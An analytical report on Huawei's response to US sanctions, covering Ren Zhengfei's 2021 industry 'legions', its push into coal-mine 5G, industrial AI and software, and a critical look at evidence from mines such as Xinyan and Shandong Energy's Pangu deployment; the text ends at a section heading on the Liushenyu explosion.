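# Ren Zhengfei's 2021 industry "legions" and Huawei's turn to industrial AI and software

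## What Ren said in 2021, and the sanctions he was answering

Ren Zhengfei is the founder and chief executive of Huawei, a Chinese company based in Shenzhen that makes telecoms networks, phones and computing equipment. In 2021, after US export controls had cut off the supply of its best phone chips, Ren directed the company to pursue customers it hardly knew, such as coal mines, ports and highways. Huawei would sell them 5G networks, software and industrial AI, meaning AI that runs or monitors physical production. To win their business, it formed "legions" ("corps" in Huawei's own English), each a single team of researchers, engineers, sales and service staff for one industry. That spring Ren also told his engineers to put far more into software. He explained this response to the sanctions mainly in an interview in February and an internal memo in May.

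### The sanctions, the phones and Honor

Ren grew up in Guizhou province, the son of two schoolteachers. He studied civil engineering and in 1974 joined the military's Engineering Corps to help build a chemical fibre factory, according to the World Economic Forum's *Ren Zhengfei*. He started Huawei in 1987 with 21,000 yuan, according to Mining Digital (2021), and became chief executive a year later. By 2019 only Samsung sold more phones than Huawei. In May of that year the US government put Huawei on the Entity List, a list of organisations that may not receive American technology without a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2019) cited a 13-count indictment that accused Huawei of breaking US sanctions on Iran, among other things. It also listed 68 foreign affiliates and set a "presumption of denial" for licence applications. Google could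 no longer supply its apps and services for new Huawei phones.

After the 2019 listing, Huawei could still have the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC make the phone processors it designed, called Kirin. In May 2020 the Commerce Department extended the controls to chips that foreign factories made for Huawei with certain US technology. In August it tightened them again, making foreign chips made with US technology as hard for Huawei to get as American ones, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Further Restricts Huawei Access to U.S. Technology* (2020). TSMC's chairman told investors that the company had taken no new Huawei orders since 15 May, Caixin Global (2020) reported, and TSMC's *2020 Annual Report* gives 15 September as the date shipments ended. Richard Yu, who ran Huawei's consumer business, admitted that the company could not make the chips itself. "This year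 may be the last generation of Huawei Kirin high-end chips," he said, in the Los Angeles Times' *Huawei says it’s running out of processing chips for smartphones* (2020).

Huawei then relied on its stockpile. It had been the world's top phone brand in the second quarter of 2020, according to Caixin Global (2021). Canalys' *Apple takes global smartphone top spot as iPhone 12 demand surges* ranked it sixth by the fourth quarter, with an estimated 32.0 million phones shipped. Its annual shipments fell from 240.6 million to 188.5 million. Those figures include Honor, Huawei's cheaper brand, which shipped more than 70 million phones a year and which Huawei sold in November 2020. Huawei's *Statement* (2020) blamed the "persistent unavailability of technical elements" and said the sale would help Honor's sellers and suppliers get through the shortage. Ren later called the sale "a forced decision".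 Under separate ownership Honor could buy chips again, and by January 2021 Canalys was reporting that its component supply had begun to resume. Huawei kept no shares. It credited the idea of the sale to more than 30 Honor dealers, though Scott Livingston's *Huawei, HONOR, and China’s Evolving State Capitalist Tool Kit*, published by CSIS, traced much of the buying group to state-backed investors, some of them close to the Shenzhen city government.

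### A lab in Taiyuan, and an earlier trip to a mine

On 9 February 2021 Ren went to Taiyuan, the capital of the coal province of Shanxi, to open the Intelligent Mining Innovation Lab, which Huawei had set up with the provincial government and local companies. Afterwards he took questions from Chinese and foreign reporters. Kirton and Goh noted for Reuters that this was his first media appearance in a year. The website NepaliTelecom published a full English transcript.

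Of the lab's 220 experts, only 53 came from Huawei, most of them electronics specialists, while more than 150 were coal mining experts from Shanxi. Ren described a joint leadership in which the coal experts had more say on mining and Huawei's staff more say on electronics. This fits his admission, a few sentences earlier, that Huawei did not know these industries well. China Daily's *Mining innovation lab launched in China's coal-rich Shanxi* (2021) lists self-cleaning cameras, low-frequency wireless transmission and ways of predicting hazards among the lab's early projects.

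Ren toured the working Xinyuan coal mine before the lab opened in the city. In *Smart technology revamps local mining industry*, dated 26 February, Yuan (2021) writes that the tour took place "two months ago", or around December 2020. Yuan does not give the exact day or say whether Ren went underground. On the same trip, Ren met Lou Yangsheng, the Communist Party secretary of Shanxi, and their agreement included the lab.

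Xinyuan, near the city of Yangquan, was Huawei's showpiece mine. *China goes deep, with 5G network in coal mine* (Sun and Zhou, 2020) describes its 5G network, which lay 534 metres underground and carried gas, temperature and humidity readings to the surface, as well as video calls. Huawei and the mine began working together in September 2019, four months after the Entity List decision but a year before TSMC stopped shipping. The collapse of the phone business therefore cannot explain why Huawei first started working in mines, though it could explain the hurry to repeat the experiment. Ren said at the launch that Huawei had "illuminated" one coal mine, one steel plant and one port in 2020, and aimed to do the same for hundreds over the next two to three years. International Mining published the quotation the same day.

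### What he promised the mines

Ren counted about 5,300 coal mines and 2,700 ore mines in China. He said that if Huawei could serve those 8,000 mines well, it could expand to mines abroad. He mentioned the Arctic regions of Canada and Russia, where few people want to live and unmanned mining would be most valuable.

Ren had two targets for the mines. Huawei would help cut staffing by 60% in "fully mechanized and intelligent mining scenarios", and cut the number of workers going underground on each shift by 10% to 20%. These percentages look hard to reconcile in English, but the Chinese is clearer. *任正非谈华为发展现状展露“信心”* (Ni and Chen, 2021), a report for the newspaper *Global Times*, gives the 60% as a cut at the intelligent coal face, where the machine cuts into the seam. Many of the people on a shift work elsewhere, on transport, ventilation or repairs. If all the savings came at the face, and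 face crews made up between a sixth and a third of the shift, a 60% cut there would reduce the whole shift by 10% to 20%. This rough calculation from Ren's numbers suggests that the smaller target is the more important one, since it covers everybody underground. He set no deadline for either target and gave no starting headcount.

The main argument for taking people out of mines is safety. Chinese mine accidents killed 573 people in 2020, according to the German trade agency GTAI. That was 22% fewer than the year before, which the agency credits to years of state effort, including the closure of loosely supervised private mines. Any later fall in deaths therefore has causes other than Huawei. Ren's most quoted line from the day was that miners would one day "wear suits and ties" at work, operating machines from a control room. GTAI's correspondent, writing that July, thought this was still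 a long way off.

### The gas detector

Ren's clearest example of the technology was a gas detector. Coal seams give off methane, which can explode when it mixes with air, so miners need to know how much of it is around the cutting machine. Ren said Shanxi's mines already had devices that prevented explosions effectively, but the system needed four cables, two for power and two for the signal. Because the mining machine was connected to the detectors, crews had to keep rewiring as it moved forward, which slowed it down.

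Huawei's design replaces the detector's two power cables with a battery and its two signal cables with a wireless link. The detector can run on less than 6 milliamps, which Ren said met the safety standard for current. Such limits are meant to keep a circuit too weak to produce a spark that could ignite the gas. The low power use also lets a small battery last 12 to 18 months. Crews can put detectors anywhere in the pit, and the machine can advance without waiting for rewiring.

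So one change helps with both safety and output, which is presumably why Ren chose it. He did not say how much faster a machine moved, and he sometimes described the system as already existing and sometimes as something Huawei was still developing with Shanxi's mines. He did give figures for his airport example, saying that staff needed about four hours to reassign boarding bridges by hand after a storm and that Huawei's system had cut this to seconds, but both examples are a supplier's account of its own product.

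### "Huawei will never pursue diversification"

A reporter from the state news agency Xinhua asked whether Huawei was diversifying, and later in the interview suggested that Ren was avoiding the subject. Ren flatly denied it both times. He argued that Microsoft supplies information services for aircraft engines without building them, and that Huawei would likewise serve mines without digging coal. Huawei offered mines basically the same platform it offered steel plants and airports, which he compared to "soil where all kinds of crops can grow".

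Whether the denial holds depends on what diversification means. Huawei did not buy mines, and much of the equipment was shared. But selling to coal companies takes different knowledge and different salespeople from selling to phone networks, and Ren conceded in the same interview that coal raised questions of chemistry and physics that were new to the company. He also promoted a programme called Nanniwan, which fits the denial badly because under it Huawei was seeking breakthroughs in music, televisions, computers and tablets as well as in coal mining and in iron and steel. The programme is named after a valley where Communist troops grew their own food in the 1940s, and Ren explained it as self-reliance in production.

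Ren made his boldest forecast when a Reuters reporter asked whether the new opportunity could offset the revenue Huawei was losing on phones, and how soon. "I think more or less within this year," he answered. That did not happen, and Huawei's revenue fell sharply in 2021. The Chinese wording is just as vague. Ni and Chen quote him as saying roughly "this year, more or less", and add in brackets that he meant offsetting the loss.

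Not much in the interview supports the forecast. Ren said the world's coal mines could generate "tens of billions of dollars", but he didn't say when or how much of that would go to Huawei. His one specific revenue estimate was for earphones, which he expected to bring in $10 billion a year and more than $3 billion in net profit. He gave no figure for what Huawei would earn from mines in 2021, when it had one showpiece mine and a lab that had opened that morning. He had better support for the weaker claim that Huawei could survive without relying on phone sales, since its revenue and profit had risen in 2020 despite the sanctions.

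### The software memo

In late May 2021, news agencies reported on an internal memo in which Ren called for a push into software. The memo compiled talks he had held with technical staff in April. Huawei gave the text to the news agency AFP, so it was apparently happy for outsiders to see it. AFP's report appears in The Jakarta Post as *Huawei CEO calls for push into software to weather US pressure* (2021).

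Ren wanted staff to "dare to lead the world" in software. According to the Reuters account in the Cyprus Mail, they were to build up HarmonyOS (Huawei's operating system for phones and other devices), MindSpore (its software for developing AI models) and other IT products. They were also to release far more code as open source, which anyone could use and adapt, and to spend boldly on people and materials. AFP found few other specifics. Ren mentioned Microsoft, Oracle and SAP in passing without saying which of their markets Huawei should enter. Ding (2021), in *Huawei to Focus on Software to Lessen Fallout of U.S. Sanctions*, reported that Huawei aimed to have HarmonyOS on 200 million of its own devices by the end of the year.

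Ren chose software because, he said, "the US will have very little control over our future development" there. He accepted that Huawei would find it hard to make advanced hardware in the short term. A company that designs chips still needs a factory to make them. TSMC's factories used American equipment, so under the 2020 rules Washington could block Huawei's chips by restricting TSMC. Writing software requires no such factory, and open-source code is even harder to take away because copies are already public.

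Huawei had already lost a lot of software to the sanctions, which weakens this argument. When it lost Google's services, it also lost the tools that most Android apps depend on, and it developed HarmonyOS partly to replace them. The US could not stop Huawei from writing an operating system, but it could leave Huawei with the much harder job of getting app developers and foreign customers to use it. HarmonyOS phones also needed the same scarce chips as other phones. Ren told staff that once Huawei dominated Europe, the Asia Pacific and Africa, it could keep American companies out of its territory if their standards did not match Huawei's. Huawei was then losing phone sales in most of its markets, so this was more a way to rally staff than a plan.

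### Were the mines about chips?

In the memo, Ren tied software directly to the trouble with hardware, but he never made that argument about mines. In Taiyuan he said that 5G's main purpose was to connect businesses, where earlier networks had connected homes and people. He said that most technology companies had not thought of mining as a market, and that there were thousands of mines to sell to. He had started in Shanxi because its government was keen. He also said that Huawei was looking for "new opportunities for survival", which links mining to the sanctions in a general way. He did not say anywhere in the interview that a mine needs fewer chips made with the newest manufacturing methods than a phone does.

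That explanation is a reasonable inference by the press. A wireless gas sensor that runs on 6 milliamps does not need a top-end phone processor, and a business with 8,000 possible customers does not need chips by the hundred million. Within the company, Eric Xu, one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, came closest to confirming the explanation when he said Huawei was investing heavily in businesses less reliant on US chip technology. But the examples Reuters gave were autonomous driving and cloud computing. The inference also has limits, because a 5G mine still needs base stations and computers, and Reuters reported in May 2021 that questions remained over Huawei's ability to supply even telecoms equipment.

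Ren was surprisingly relaxed about chips that February. He thought it "extremely unlikely" that the US would take Huawei off the Entity List, and he ruled out investing in chipmaking, saying, "Turning sand to silicon isn't our thing." He predicted that the US, Europe and Japan would build too many chip factories and that sellers would one day beg Huawei to buy.

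## The industry legions: how they were built and reorganised

Before 2021 Huawei ran its businesses through what Ren called "general matrix models", in which employees answer both to a function or product line and to a market. Huawei also tended to keep research and marketing apart, according to Caixin's *Smarting From Dismal Phone Sales, Huawei Looks to Logistics and Energy* (2021), so a customer's complaint could pass through several departments before it reached anyone who could develop a solution. This mattered less in phone networks, where Huawei already knew what its customers needed, than in coal, which it knew very little about.

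### From a dirty camera to a laboratory

A legion takes people out of those departments. In the Taiyuan interview on Nepali Telecom, Ren listed members ranging from scientists doing basic research to the staff who deliver and service the finished system. The team runs as an independent business unit, so the people who hear complaints work alongside those who design the product. Ren wanted to get new products to market sooner.

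Guo Zhenxing, who ran marketing and solutions for the coal legion, gave the Chinese outlet Yicai an example in spring 2022. techlife.app published the interview in English as *Exclusive Disclosure Of Huawei Coal Mine Corps Combat Mode*. Mines complained that underground cameras got so dirty that workers had to clean the lenses every three days. The legion advertised the problem inside Huawei and offered a reward. The 2012 Laboratories, Huawei's research arm, had been working on a non-stick film for six years, but the researchers had no idea coal mines might want it. In an underground trial, a camera with the film gave a clear picture for 49 days without cleaning. Huawei had a prototype by the time of the interview but had not started production.

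The story doesn't quite fit Ren's definition. As Guo said, the 2012 Laboratories are not part of the legion, so the film's inventors were never on the team, and the legion's contribution was to find them. Guo also said that new versions of coal applications used to take 6 to 12 months and now took weeks. But he credited the faster releases to a common software architecture for mines, which an ordinary product department could presumably have built too.

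### Google, and the test for needing scientists

Ren said that Huawei had borrowed the idea from Google. Li, writing for the Chinese site Laoyaoba in 2022, describes Google's version as groups of 50 or 60 people, including scientists, engineers and marketing experts, who aim to be the best in the world at something. Neither Ren nor Li names a particular Google team, so Ren's claim is hard to check, but the sizes match. Ge, in *Huawei marches into smart manufacturing as US sanctions hit its consumer businesses*, reports that the first five legions had more than 300 staff, or about 60 each. That was roughly one in 600 of Huawei's employees, who numbered 195,000 in 2021 according to IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei reinvents itself via 5G-enabled digitalized services*, which reprints a South China Morning Post report.

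Ren's test for using the legion model was "whether scientists are needed in the frontline operating team". If not, Huawei would keep the matrix. He thought airports and ports posed "essentially a mathematical issue", and a fairly easy one. An airport has to assign planes to gates, and a port has to assign cranes to containers. Once Huawei has the data, mathematicians can work on these problems from an office. Coal also involves chemistry and physics. In August 2021 Ren told Huawei's researchers that young recruits in the coal legion were adapting a density method used by the geophysicist Huang Danian to locate water-bearing layers in mines. Such work depends on the ground at a particular mine, which would explain why a coal team wants scientists close by.

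By this test, coal should have a legion while ports and airports stay in the matrix. Yet Huawei gave ports a legion eight months after the interview and airports one in March 2022, though Ren had also said that extending the model would depend on demand. By 2023 the company was giving a much broader reason. Zhang (2023), in *华为制造军团成立一周年成绩单*, quotes Huawei as saying that its technology and its customers' problems did not match well. Sometimes the technology fell short, and sometimes customers wanted it but nobody could combine the pieces into something that worked for them. Almost any industry would qualify on those grounds, including those that did not need a physicist.

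### Five units, then twenty

By the time of the Taiyuan interview, the former president of Huawei's Latin America region was already chairman of the coal legion. Guo returned that month from a vice president's job in northeast Europe. On 2 August Ren told researchers that Huawei would form legions for ports, airports, data centre energy, coal and inverters, which convert a solar panel's current for the grid. Kankanews (2021) published the talk, *江山代有人才出*, in full. In it, Ren asked whether Huawei could supply intelligent services to 70% of the world's ports within three years, and whether the coal legion's technology could mature in two to three years and then go worldwide.

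Huawei created the next four legions in an internal note of 11 October. Xun Su became chief executive of customs and ports, Ma Yue of smart highways, Charles Yang of data centre energy and Chen Guoguang of solar power. According to Caixin, Yang and Chen were to report to Hou Jinlong, president of Huawei Digital Power Technologies. Yang had run Huawei's Middle East business, while Xun and Ma came from the division that sells to companies and public bodies. Chen was already president of Huawei's solar business, so that legion was at least partly an existing business under a new name.

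Huawei held a founding ceremony at its Songshan Lake campus in late October. Deng's *Battered by US sanctions, Huawei founder Ren Zhengfei vows to keep fighting* counts four new "army groups", while Zhang counts five legions because Zhang includes coal. Fifteen more units followed in 2022. Global Times lists the ten announced that spring, and techlife.app's *Ren Zhengfei, Huawei's Third Army Group, Believes In Winning Wars* names the five launched on 26 May.

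| Launched | Units |
| --- | --- |
| Early 2021 | Coal mines |
| October 2021 | Customs and ports; smart highways; data centre energy; solar power |
| March 2022 | Electric power; government services; airports and railways; interactive media; sports and health; display chips; industrial park networks; data centre networks; data centre bases; site and module power |
| May 2022 | Digital finance; site energy; machine vision; manufacturing; public utilities |

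The usual total of 20 legions is a bit misleading. The legions for display chips and data centre networks were built around products that Huawei could sell to many industries, and the site energy legion was formed only two months after one for site and module power. Manufacturing and public utilities began as "system departments", so strictly there were 18 legions. According to Zhang's report, the manufacturing unit was also a legion by May 2023, with Liu Chao as its chief executive.

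Ren told the March 2022 meeting that the change would shorten the links between customers' needs, product development and maintenance. Zhou Xibing, a technology expert who follows Huawei, told the Global Times that he saw the new legions as part of Nanniwan, the self-reliance programme, and as a way to depend less on phones. Ge describes the first five legions as less dependent on semiconductors than Huawei's existing units. This is plausible for highways and coal, but a legion for display chips needs chips, even if they are not the most advanced kind.

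### Did Ren lead them himself?

Ge writes that Ren would personally lead each of the first five units. If this means running them, it is almost certainly wrong, because Caixin's report of the October note names a chief executive for each of the four new legions, and coal had its own chairman. Li more plausibly writes that Ren directly supervised the legions and that they ranked with Huawei's main business units. Even this fits the two energy legions poorly, since Yang and Chen answered to Hou. Ren acted more as a patron, announcing the plans, speaking at the launches and, with other company leaders, presenting the May 2022 units with their flags.

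### What four years of legions show

Several of these units lasted. The electric power legion, formed in March 2022, still used that name in 2026 when it published Huawei's *智慧电力案例集* (2026), a collection of customer cases. The finance legion also survived, though Huawei (2026) called it the "Digital Finance BU" in an English press release that March. Jason Cao, who headed it in 2022, was still its chief executive.

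This is decent evidence that Huawei was committed to the legions, since a company that only wanted to reassure its staff after losing its phone business could have held the ceremonies and quietly sent everyone back to their departments. It is weak evidence that the legions succeeded, because a company can keep a loss-making unit going for years if it thinks the market will matter one day. Titles and reporting lines don't show whether a mine bought a system or whether the system worked once installed. Outsiders would need sales figures or customer reports to judge that, and Huawei declined to give the South China Morning Post the financial details of its showcase projects.

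### Objections from inside and outside

At the August 2021 meeting, a researcher from Noah's Ark Lab, Huawei's AI laboratory, told Ren that the company was making demands that sometimes conflicted. It wanted experts to join commercial campaigns and also wanted deep basic research, the researcher said, but people on campaigns had no time for research, and deep research might not reach a product for years.

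Ren answered that the company was not one person. Some people would work on theory, others would take their "scalpels" to commercial problems, and nobody would have to switch. This answers the individual researcher's worry better than the company's, because the laboratory still loses every good researcher who joins a legion. Ren also admitted that Huawei had no system yet for evaluating people strong in both theory and practice. This gap matters because legions need those people most.

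Matthew Ball, chief analyst at the research firm Canalys, doubted that the strategy was new, calling it "an extension of what Huawei has done for years" in its sales to businesses, even before the sanctions. The solar legion and Huawei's work at the Xinyuan mine, which began in 2019, support his view. But Ball was talking about what Huawei sold. The legions changed who worked with whom, which can improve an existing business.

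In May 2022 Ren told the newest units to work out how they would serve clients around the world. But that November Li Junfeng, chief executive of the airport legion, said that airports and roads were key infrastructure and that expanding abroad was difficult. He had no short-term plans for global expansion, though he expected some changes the following year.

Verdict, a British business site, objected to coal itself. In October 2021 it noted that Huawei was seeking business from coal mines while Ken Hu, then its rotating chairman, was telling a conference in Dubai that his industry must "get ready to go green". Hu was talking about cutting the power used by Huawei's products, sites and data centres, which would not reduce the amount of coal its customers mined. Huawei announced its solar legion that same week, and pointing to it would have answered the criticism better.

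### Ten industries and 66 sub-units

In 2025 Huawei reorganised its industry teams again. Tao Jingwen, the deputy chairman of the supervisory board who now directs the teams, described the new structure at the Huawei Connect conference on 18 September 2026. *华为陶景文：智能科技公司要帮助千行百业善用AI* (Zhao, 2026) reports that Huawei now has legions and system departments for ten industries, with 66 smaller ones beneath them for narrower fields.

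The new structure is largely the 2021 idea on a larger scale. Research, marketing, sales and service still work together, and Tao still described a "short chain" between customer and developer. He wanted experts on customers' production sites with mud on their feet. But in 2021 Ren picked out coal because it needed scientists, and the new structure covers ten whole industries, so his test can no longer have much influence on which industries get a legion. Tao's ten industries also leave no obvious place for product units such as display chips.

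Huawei has added two squads, one to advance its computing platform and the other a small, agile strike team. They build shared tools and package complicated technology so that customers can plug it in and use it. With 66 specialist teams, Huawei probably needs such squads to keep several teams from solving the same problem separately. The squads also restore some of the sharing across departments that a matrix structure provides.

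Huawei also organises what it sells around the ten industries. At a Shenzhen event in July 2026, it promoted a strategy called "10+95+N", which e-works (2026) describes as covering ten industries and 95 frequent, valuable uses of its technology. Huawei planned to develop more than 60 products for them with its partners.

### Seven steps into production

Tao also presented a method for getting AI out of demonstrations and into daily work. Huawei already had a three-step version called ACT, which its head of enterprise sales promoted in Chen's *Breaking New Ground to Industrial Intelligence*. The new one has seven steps, which Zhidongxi's *华为发布AI行业落地新路径* (2026) sets out:

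1. Learn the business logic of the industry.
2. Choose a core use for AI.
3. Solve the technical and engineering problems.
4. Deploy the system and put it into production.
5. Extend it along the business process to related tasks.
6. Work with developers and partners across the industry.
7. Keep raising the industry's use of AI.

The second step gets the most guidance. A joint team of business experts and AI specialists goes through twelve questions about a proposed use, covering its value to the business, the quality of the data, whether the technology can do the job and whether the organisation is ready. Tao thought that much of a project's success depended on finding the right use.

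The fourth step is the most demanding because it defines what counts as finished. The team has to connect the trial product to the customer's production system, install it on the customer's own computing infrastructure and keep it in routine operation. The team moves on to the next use only when the current one works. The last two steps are much vaguer, and it is hard to see how a team would know it had completed them.

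The order also reflects a worry about AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with some independence. Tao warned that a company with many separate agents and no process to organise them could magnify its existing problems and even bring down its systems. Huawei therefore sells a set of tools called DIMAK (data, infrastructure, models, agents and knowledge) alongside the method. The work includes deciding what each agent may do and who is responsible for it.

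Tao promised that Huawei would not take on work that belongs to the industry. Ren had set much the same limit in 2021, when he denied that Huawei was diversifying, but it is harder to keep to now because Tao wants companies to redesign their processes around people and AI together. He compared this to designing a new car instead of putting an engine in an old carriage. A supplier that helps a steelmaker redesign its processes will be much more involved in its business than one that sells it a wireless gas detector.

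## What the mines and ports show

Mines need a reliable underground signal before they can move workers to the surface. GSMA's *5G Smart Mining Project of Lvliang Xinyan Coal Mine* (2022), a case study from the mobile industry's trade association, describes a mine in Shanxi with dozens of kilometres of tunnels. Staff had to read meters in person, and production data, communications and management ran on separate networks. Xinyan (a different mine from Xinyuan, Huawei's showpiece) moved all three onto one 5G network. China Mobile's Shanxi branch won the contract in July 2020 and installed 55 sets of equipment in three months, with Huawei as the equipment vendor. That November, the mine ran a coal face remotely for the first time, making 11 cuts and producing about 10,000 tonnes in one shift.

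The mine then connected other machinery to the network, and GSMA lists the jobs this removed:

| System | Jobs cut |
| --- | --- |
| Main shaft hoist | 8 |
| Underground substation | 8 |
| Second shaft winch | 5 |
| Rope haulage for mine cars | 12 |
| Chairlift for miners | 2 |
| Drainage pumps | 2 |
| Electric locomotives | 1 per locomotive |

That makes 37 jobs, plus the locomotive drivers. GSMA also reports that mechanised mining saves 9.75 million yuan a year in labour at 150,000 yuan per person, which works out at 65 people. Because this saving is for mechanised mining, the two counts may cover different workers. Without the size of the whole workforce, neither count can show whether Xinyan met Ren's 2021 target of taking 10% to 20% of each shift out of the mine.

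Very little of this is AI. The pumps start when the water reaches a set level, and their controls run on Siemens hardware. The locomotives, which can drive themselves, are the clearest exception. But simple automation can still pay for itself. GSMA, whose members sell 5G networks, puts the average price at 0.6 million yuan per system. At that price, eight systems would cost 4.8 million yuan, or about half of one year's reported labour saving. That cost excludes the 5G network and the mining machinery.

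Remote mining also needs a good picture of the coal face, which is too long and narrow for a single camera to cover. Huawei's software joins data from along the tunnel into one continuous live video, which operators on the surface use to control the machines. Ren described this system to programming contest winners and their coaches in November 2025, according to the minutes, *A Library Talk in the Lecture Hall at the Lianqiu Lake Campus* (2025).

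### Pangu at Shandong Energy

AI has a much bigger role in the project that Huawei launched with the coal company Shandong Energy and its subsidiary Yunding Technology on 18 July 2023. It uses a mining version of Pangu, Huawei's family of large AI models. JW Insights' *China's tech conglomerate Huawei and Shandong Energy Group collaborate* reports that the project was Pangu's first commercial use in coal mining. The companies began with 21 uses at the mines of two Shandong Energy subsidiaries. They train the model centrally and run it near the machines, and they say it needs only a few examples to learn a new task.

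The best-documented use concerns rock bursts, in which rock under great pressure breaks violently into a tunnel. Crews drill holes to relieve the stress, and someone has to check that they drilled them properly. At the Lilou and Xinjulong mines, Pangu examines images of the drilling. FutureCIO's *Huawei and Shandong Energy launched Pangu Mine Model* reports that this check now takes 10 minutes instead of three days, and that the reviewers' workload fell by 82%. These figures come from the companies, but they are believable because reviewing images is slow for people and easy to automate. They measure the speed of checking, and the companies gave no figures for rock bursts before and after the mines began using Pangu.

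Mines also use image recognition to check the conveyor belts that carry coal out for foreign objects and pile-ups, which inspectors used to find on foot. China Energy News (2026) quotes Huawei exhibition staff as saying that the system is more than 95% accurate and that Huawei and its partners have developed over 100 mining algorithms. The accuracy figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many alarms are false and how many hazards the system misses, because a system that never raised an alarm would be 99.9% accurate if one image in a thousand showed a foreign object.

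By June 2026 Pangu had spread to more mines. *AI+煤矿，一线大家谈* (2026), a collection of statements by mine managers and engineers on the Chinese portal Sina, covers two that use it. Xinglongzhuang, another Shandong Energy mine, runs AI on 512 channels across 14 areas of work. Pingbao, which belongs to a different group, uses Pangu for more than ten kinds of analysis of workers' behaviour, the underground environment and equipment.

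Xinglongzhuang's manager said that no more than seven people per shift now work at its automated coal face. That crew is small, but the face is still staffed, whereas Ren had told the contest winners that China "has realized unmanned coal mining". The manager gave no earlier figure, so we can't tell whether the mine met Ren's 2021 target of a 60% cut in workers at the face.

The engineers were more cautious than the managers. Xinglongzhuang's chief engineer said that models still adapted poorly to complex geology, and he wanted AI to use geological forecasts to adjust the cutting machine automatically. A Pingbao executive complained of high conversion costs and a shortage of people who understand both mining and AI. Engineers at two Huayang group mines described false alarms, missed hazards and old equipment that was incompatible with the new systems. Their wording was almost identical, so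 the collection probably contains prepared statements, which makes the complaints more notable.

### Open pits and ports

Driverless trucks suit open pits, where satellites can help them navigate. By 2021 Huawei was testing them with the Beijing company TAGE Idriver at the Bayan Obo mine in Inner Mongolia, where they could reach 35 kilometres an hour and park precisely, according to GTAI. Ren said in 2025 that hundreds of haul trucks and excavators were working in open pits without drivers, but he did not say how many used Huawei's technology.

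Two of Huawei's mining projects from 2026 are more modest. In September Huawei and Anhui Conch Cement launched a platform for managing open-pit mines. International Cement Review's *Conch Cement and Huawei expand AI collaboration* (2026) describes it as a digital twin, a computer model of a real site that is updated with data from the site. A digital twin can work without AI, and the article doesn't explain what AI does in this one or give any results.

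Huawei's project at Kinsevere, a mine in the Democratic Republic of Congo, is mainly a network. Huawei (2026) installed three base stations, two of them on trailers, and reports 99.9% wireless coverage. It also supplied data storage, and the mine launched a system that shows dispatchers where trucks and excavators are and how much fuel they use. Huawei mentions AI only as something the stored data could support later. The mine had been relying on unstable Wi-Fi, so a better network may well be what it needed most. The project is also some evidence that Huawei can sell to mines abroad, as Ren had hoped in 2021, though one project doesn't show how large that business is.

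There is much less evidence from ports. Ren told the contest winners that Tianjin port could load, unload and stack containers and clear them through customs without people, and that the port of Chancay in Peru could do the same. He gave no figures for staff, cargo or costs, and he did not say which parts of either system came from Huawei. Two ports are too few to judge how close Huawei came to serving 70% of the world's ports, the goal he had raised in 2021.

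### Ren's percentages

To show the contest winners how valuable industrial AI could be, Ren said that AI models could make coal preparation 0.1% more precise and invited them to multiply that by 4 billion tonnes. The result is 4 million tonnes, or about nine hours of China's coal output. The 4 billion figure is reasonable, since China mined 3.84 billion tonnes in 2020, but the multiplication depends on two assumptions.

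The total depends on all the coal going through a preparation plant that gets the same improvement, and on better precision producing extra coal. Preparation separates coal from rock, often in a dense liquid in which coal floats and rock sinks. At Xinglongzhuang, AI adjusts the density of the liquid according to how much ash is in the cleaned coal, which the chief engineer said recovers more coal. But a more precise plant could also remove more rock from the product, which would make the coal cleaner but reduce the tonnage. If, for illustration, 70% of the coal went through improved plants and half of the gain became extra yield, the total would fall to 1.4 million tonnes.

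Ren also cited a 1% improvement in blast furnaces. The AI helps control the temperature in each layer and predicts the silicon content of the iron two hours ahead, so that operators can adjust the mix of fuel and ore. Ren first called the 1% a gain in efficiency and later a gain in smelting capacity, and then asked how much coal it would save. A gain in capacity is not necessarily a gain in efficiency, because a furnace that makes 1% more iron with 1% more fuel saves no coal per tonne.

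Guo Zhenxing, a Huawei vice president formerly of the coal legion, gave a more useful figure in 2026. China Energy News quotes him as saying that predicting furnace temperatures can cut costs by 5 to 10 yuan per tonne of molten iron. At that rate, a plant that makes 5 million tonnes a year would save 25 to 50 million yuan annually, which it could compare with the price of the system. This is a supplier's estimate, but a steelmaker could check it against its own accounts.

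### What counts as an intelligent mine

China had 1,066 intelligent coal mines at the end of 2025, and intelligent capacity made up more than 65% of its total coal capacity, according to China National Coal Association figures cited in Xinhua's *Smart technologies power high-quality development of China's mining industry* (2026). The article also reports over 4,000 driverless mining trucks. The number of intelligent mines is only about a fifth of the 5,300 mines Ren counted in 2021, so the intelligent ones are probably much larger than average.

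A coal mine in Guizhou can be labelled intelligent and still have faces where people work much as before. Under the provincial energy bureau's *贵州省智能煤矿评定办法（2024版）* (2024), mines apply voluntarily for one of three grades. The lowest grade requires only one intelligent coal face or one intelligent tunnelling face, along with supporting systems in at least one district of the mine. Other provinces may have different rules.

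A mine can be called intelligent without using much AI. *新一代智能煤矿人工智能赋能技术研究综述*, a Taiyuan University of Technology review by Fu, Qin and colleagues, distinguishes first-stage intelligent mines from a new generation built around AI models. It treats the move from one to the other as still under way.

Huawei can claim only part of this growth. The government issued its policy on intelligent coal mines in 2020, before Huawei had a coal legion, and *煤矿智能化建设指南（2021年版）* (2021) turned it into detailed national guidance. Mines also buy from many suppliers. Xinhua names a company that makes inspection robots and another whose robots sort coal from rock. A subsidiary of the state-owned China Energy group develops its own systems for locating miners. To estimate Huawei's contribution, researchers would need to know how many of the 1,066 mines use its equipment and what they would have bought otherwise.

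Changes in mine deaths are even harder to attribute. The 573 deaths in 2020 came from 434 accidents in mines of all kinds. Coal mines alone had 316 deaths in 2019, according to GSMA, or 0.083 per million tonnes, five times the American rate. A later total would be comparable only if it covered the same kinds of mines. Even then, further mine closures or limits on how many people work underground could explain a fall.

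Engineers outside Huawei have studied whether the technology is ready, and their findings cast some doubt on Ren's statement that gas explosions can be predicted. Liu's review of research on intelligent ventilation, *矿井智能通风研究进展及展望*, finds that sensors are still not stable or accurate enough, and that nobody has solved real-time recognition of disasters that combine fire and gas. Jia (2025), an engineer at a coal mine in Changzhi, Shanxi, found in *煤矿安全监控系统智能化水平提升研究* that existing safety systems were poorly connected to one another and weak at analysing the data they collected. He submitted the paper in April 2023, so some of this may have improved.

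These are technical assessments and don't measure injuries or jobs. A proper test of safety would compare injuries per hour worked underground at similar mines, before and after some of them adopted the technology. Simply comparing intelligent mines with others would be misleading, since large and well-funded mines may have been safer to begin with.

### The Liushenyu explosion

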